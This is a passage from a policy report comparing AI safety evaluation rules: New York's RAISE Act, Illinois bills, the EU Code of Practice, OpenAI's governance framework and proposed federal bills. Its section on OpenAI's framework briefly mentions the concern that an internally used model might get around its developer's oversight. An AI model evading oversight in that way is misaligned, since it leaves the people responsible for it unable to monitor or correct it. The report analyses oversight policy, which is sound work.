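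New York will also have a dedicated regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers have to register with it by 1 January, and it opened its registration portal in November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Financial Services office can add reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to restore a duty to document tests, although a developer could argue that the office had exceeded its authority because the legislature had removed that duty.

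Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws but also requires large developers to have a third-party audit every year, a requirement that New York dropped. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. How far the audits open an evaluation to scrutiny will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor that only checks that the company ran the tests its framework required would not notice that the software had crashed in eight of the 30 attacks.

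### The EU Code of Practice

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with *systemic risk* most strictly. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate other models. The *Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did that year, has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

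A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a *Model Report* by the time it puts a model on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it first sends an interim version. In the report, the signatory must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion, how it ran and scored its tests, and how it tried to draw out the model's full ability. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them.

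The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the example of the 30 attacks, only 10 runs tested the model's ability. The chance that five randomly chosen transcripts would all come from those 10 is about 0.2%, so the AI Office would almost certainly see that something had gone wrong. Random samples are less likely to catch a rare event. If the model nearly succeeded in just one run, five samples would have a 17% chance of including it. The Code also calls for any transcript that materially adds to the understanding of a risk, but the developer decides which ones do, at least until the AI Office asks for more.

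By default, signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. One of the two exceptions applies if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. This exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, but developers could exploit it by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

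The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. One of the Code's conditions is that the new model should not score meaningfully higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and Opus 5 had scored slightly higher on virology questions. To use the exception, a developer would have to explain to the AI Office why a difference like that was negligible, though outsiders would probably see much less of the explanation.

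The developer has to publish only summaries of its framework and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out information that is commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards if made public. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines, including those for giving the Commission misleading information, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue,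 the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### How OpenAI maps its practice to these duties

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the company's frontier AI framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary that the EU's Code calls for. The EU's regulator is entitled to a fuller version than the one Californians can read.

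OpenAI records its assessments and safeguards in what the EU calls a Model Report and California calls a transparency report, and publishes details in system cards. As the Code requires, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the EU report needs an update. It skips the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

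In the framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", since better tools or techniques may reveal more. A reviewer could cite this passage to challenge a system card that claimed a model "cannot" do something because it had failed a test once.

The document is weaker on outside scrutiny. Under it, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and this "may include" independent evaluators. The Code requires outside evaluation by default, with exceptions. OpenAI can comply with both by using outside evaluators whenever the Code requires them. California fines a developer for breaking its own framework, but OpenAI could not easily break this one by forgoing outside evaluators, because it only commits to the possibility of using them.

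OpenAI also kept its older *Preparedness Framework*, which contains practices that go beyond what the law requires. Only the new document is its framework for SB 53, so the two are not equally binding. Keeping them separate is sensible because the older one uses different definitions and OpenAI wants to keep revising it. If OpenAI broke a promise found only in the older document, it probably would not be violating its SB 53 framework. It could still face a penalty if its statements about managing catastrophic risk had become misleading.

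The framework also shows that testing has not caught up with one of the law's requirements. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including *harmful manipulation*, such as using a model to distort an election. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. That may be right, but relying on monitoring would leave the AI Office with much less evidence on manipulation than on hacking when OpenAI releases a model.

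OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has released but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around the company's oversight. This roughly matches SB 53, which requires a framework to address the risks of internal use. The framework gives outsiders little information when they ask about an unreleased model.

### Three federal bills

No federal statute requires developers to open their safety evaluations to outside scrutiny, but members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

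The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards. The developer's own evaluation would matter much less because the government would produce its own evidence. The draft would also cover companies that keep a dangerous model for themselves, which would be missed by a duty that applies only when a developer makes a public claim.

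Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer applying for a licence has to persuade someone that its model is safe, so it would nearly always rely on tests. The regulator could refuse a licence if it found the evidence inadequate, much as European regulators can refuse to approve a pesticide whose maker withholds a study. The bill would use independent verification organisations instead of embedding government testers.

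Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers but impose no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supported the bill, argued in a statement in Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better. Competition might produce faster and more skilled verifiers, but it might also reward the most lenient ones unless the government can punish those that miss obvious problems.

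The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model attacked someone's systems without being instructed to, the victim could sue and might obtain the relevant tests through discovery. Evaluators inside the company would probably see the tests much sooner, but a victim would not have to wait for the government to act.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The White House is moving much faster than Congress, but a later administration could undo its policy more easily than a statute.

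Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other advocacy groups want the statute to require audits. In September, they wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", arguing that companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. METR's reviews partly support this argument, since Anthropic could redact its evidence and could have vetoed one of the reviews.

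### A liability shield for publishing a report

In February 2026, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

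OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444 (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). But the bill stalled, and its last recorded action was on 22 May, when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

In an ordinary negligence suit, a victim can win by proving that the developer was careless. Under SB 3444's shield, a victim of the worst harms would have had to prove at least recklessness if the developer had posted the required documents on its website.

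This proposal comes closest to giving reliance legal weight, because the developer would be asking a court to dismiss the claim on the basis of its safety documents. The case for outside scrutiny would also be strong, since the victim could lose a remedy partly because of a report that no independent party had checked. Congress took the opposite approach with lenders, which lose their privilege over self-tests if they use the results as a defence.

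Supporters could argue that the shield would encourage companies to publish. That argument was already much weaker when Cunningham introduced the bill, because California was requiring large developers to publish similar documents. A stronger argument is that the shield would protect companies from ruinous lawsuits over harms they could not foresee. But that is a reason to limit liability for developers that took good care, and publishing a report is poor evidence that a developer did so.

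Victims might still have obtained the failed tests through discovery, because a developer that released a model after seeing its safeguards fail repeatedly might well have been reckless. But a victim would first have needed enough evidence of recklessness to keep the case from being dismissed.

The bill also let developers qualify for the shield by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The EU route would have involved far more scrutiny than posting two documents, because a regulator would receive the evidence. A legislature offering a shield could require a check of this kind for every developer that wants to qualify.

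### Who can challenge the evidence

| Regime | What triggers the duties | What the developer must show, and to whom | What it may withhold | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million; reports are due at release | Framework and summaries of assessments to the public; summaries on internal use to the state | Trade secrets and security details, if it describes the redaction; raw test records | Up to $1 million per violation |
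| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus registration with a state office | Same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million and very large models | Similar reports, plus an annual third-party audit from 2028 | Probably much the same as in California | Enforcement by the attorney general and the state's emergency agency |
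| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; Model Report due at release | Detailed report and test samples to the AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary | From the public, sensitive details; from the AI Office, very little | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, not passed | Advanced models, in some cases before internal use | Access or evidence for government evaluators (SAFE) or independent verifiers (the other two) | Nothing is settled until a bill passes | The government could block a model |
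| Illinois SB 3444, stalled | A developer seeking protection from liability | A safety protocol and a transparency report to the public | Anything those documents need not contain | Loss of the shield |

No current AI law makes its requirements depend mainly on whether a developer relies on a safety evaluation. Bans on misleading statements do depend on what a developer chooses to say, and the duty to follow a framework depends on what it has promised. The EU, however, requires a developer to justify releasing its model and to support that justification with evidence, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by keeping quiet about its tests, as it could if the requirement applied only to public claims.

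None of these laws gives the people at risk many rights. In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and neither New York's law nor the Illinois audit law lets private parties sue for violations. New York will let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but its office may review their reports and does not have to. These laws mostly leave other legal remedies intact, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary lawsuit and ask for the tests in discovery.

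The EU goes slightly further. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a concrete risk across the EU. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint, with reasons, if they think its developer has broken the Act. For example, a firm that sells hospital software could complain that the model it uses never had the outside evaluation it needed. The complaint would not entitle the firm to read the Model Report, so it would have to base its case on the public summary and its own tests of the model.
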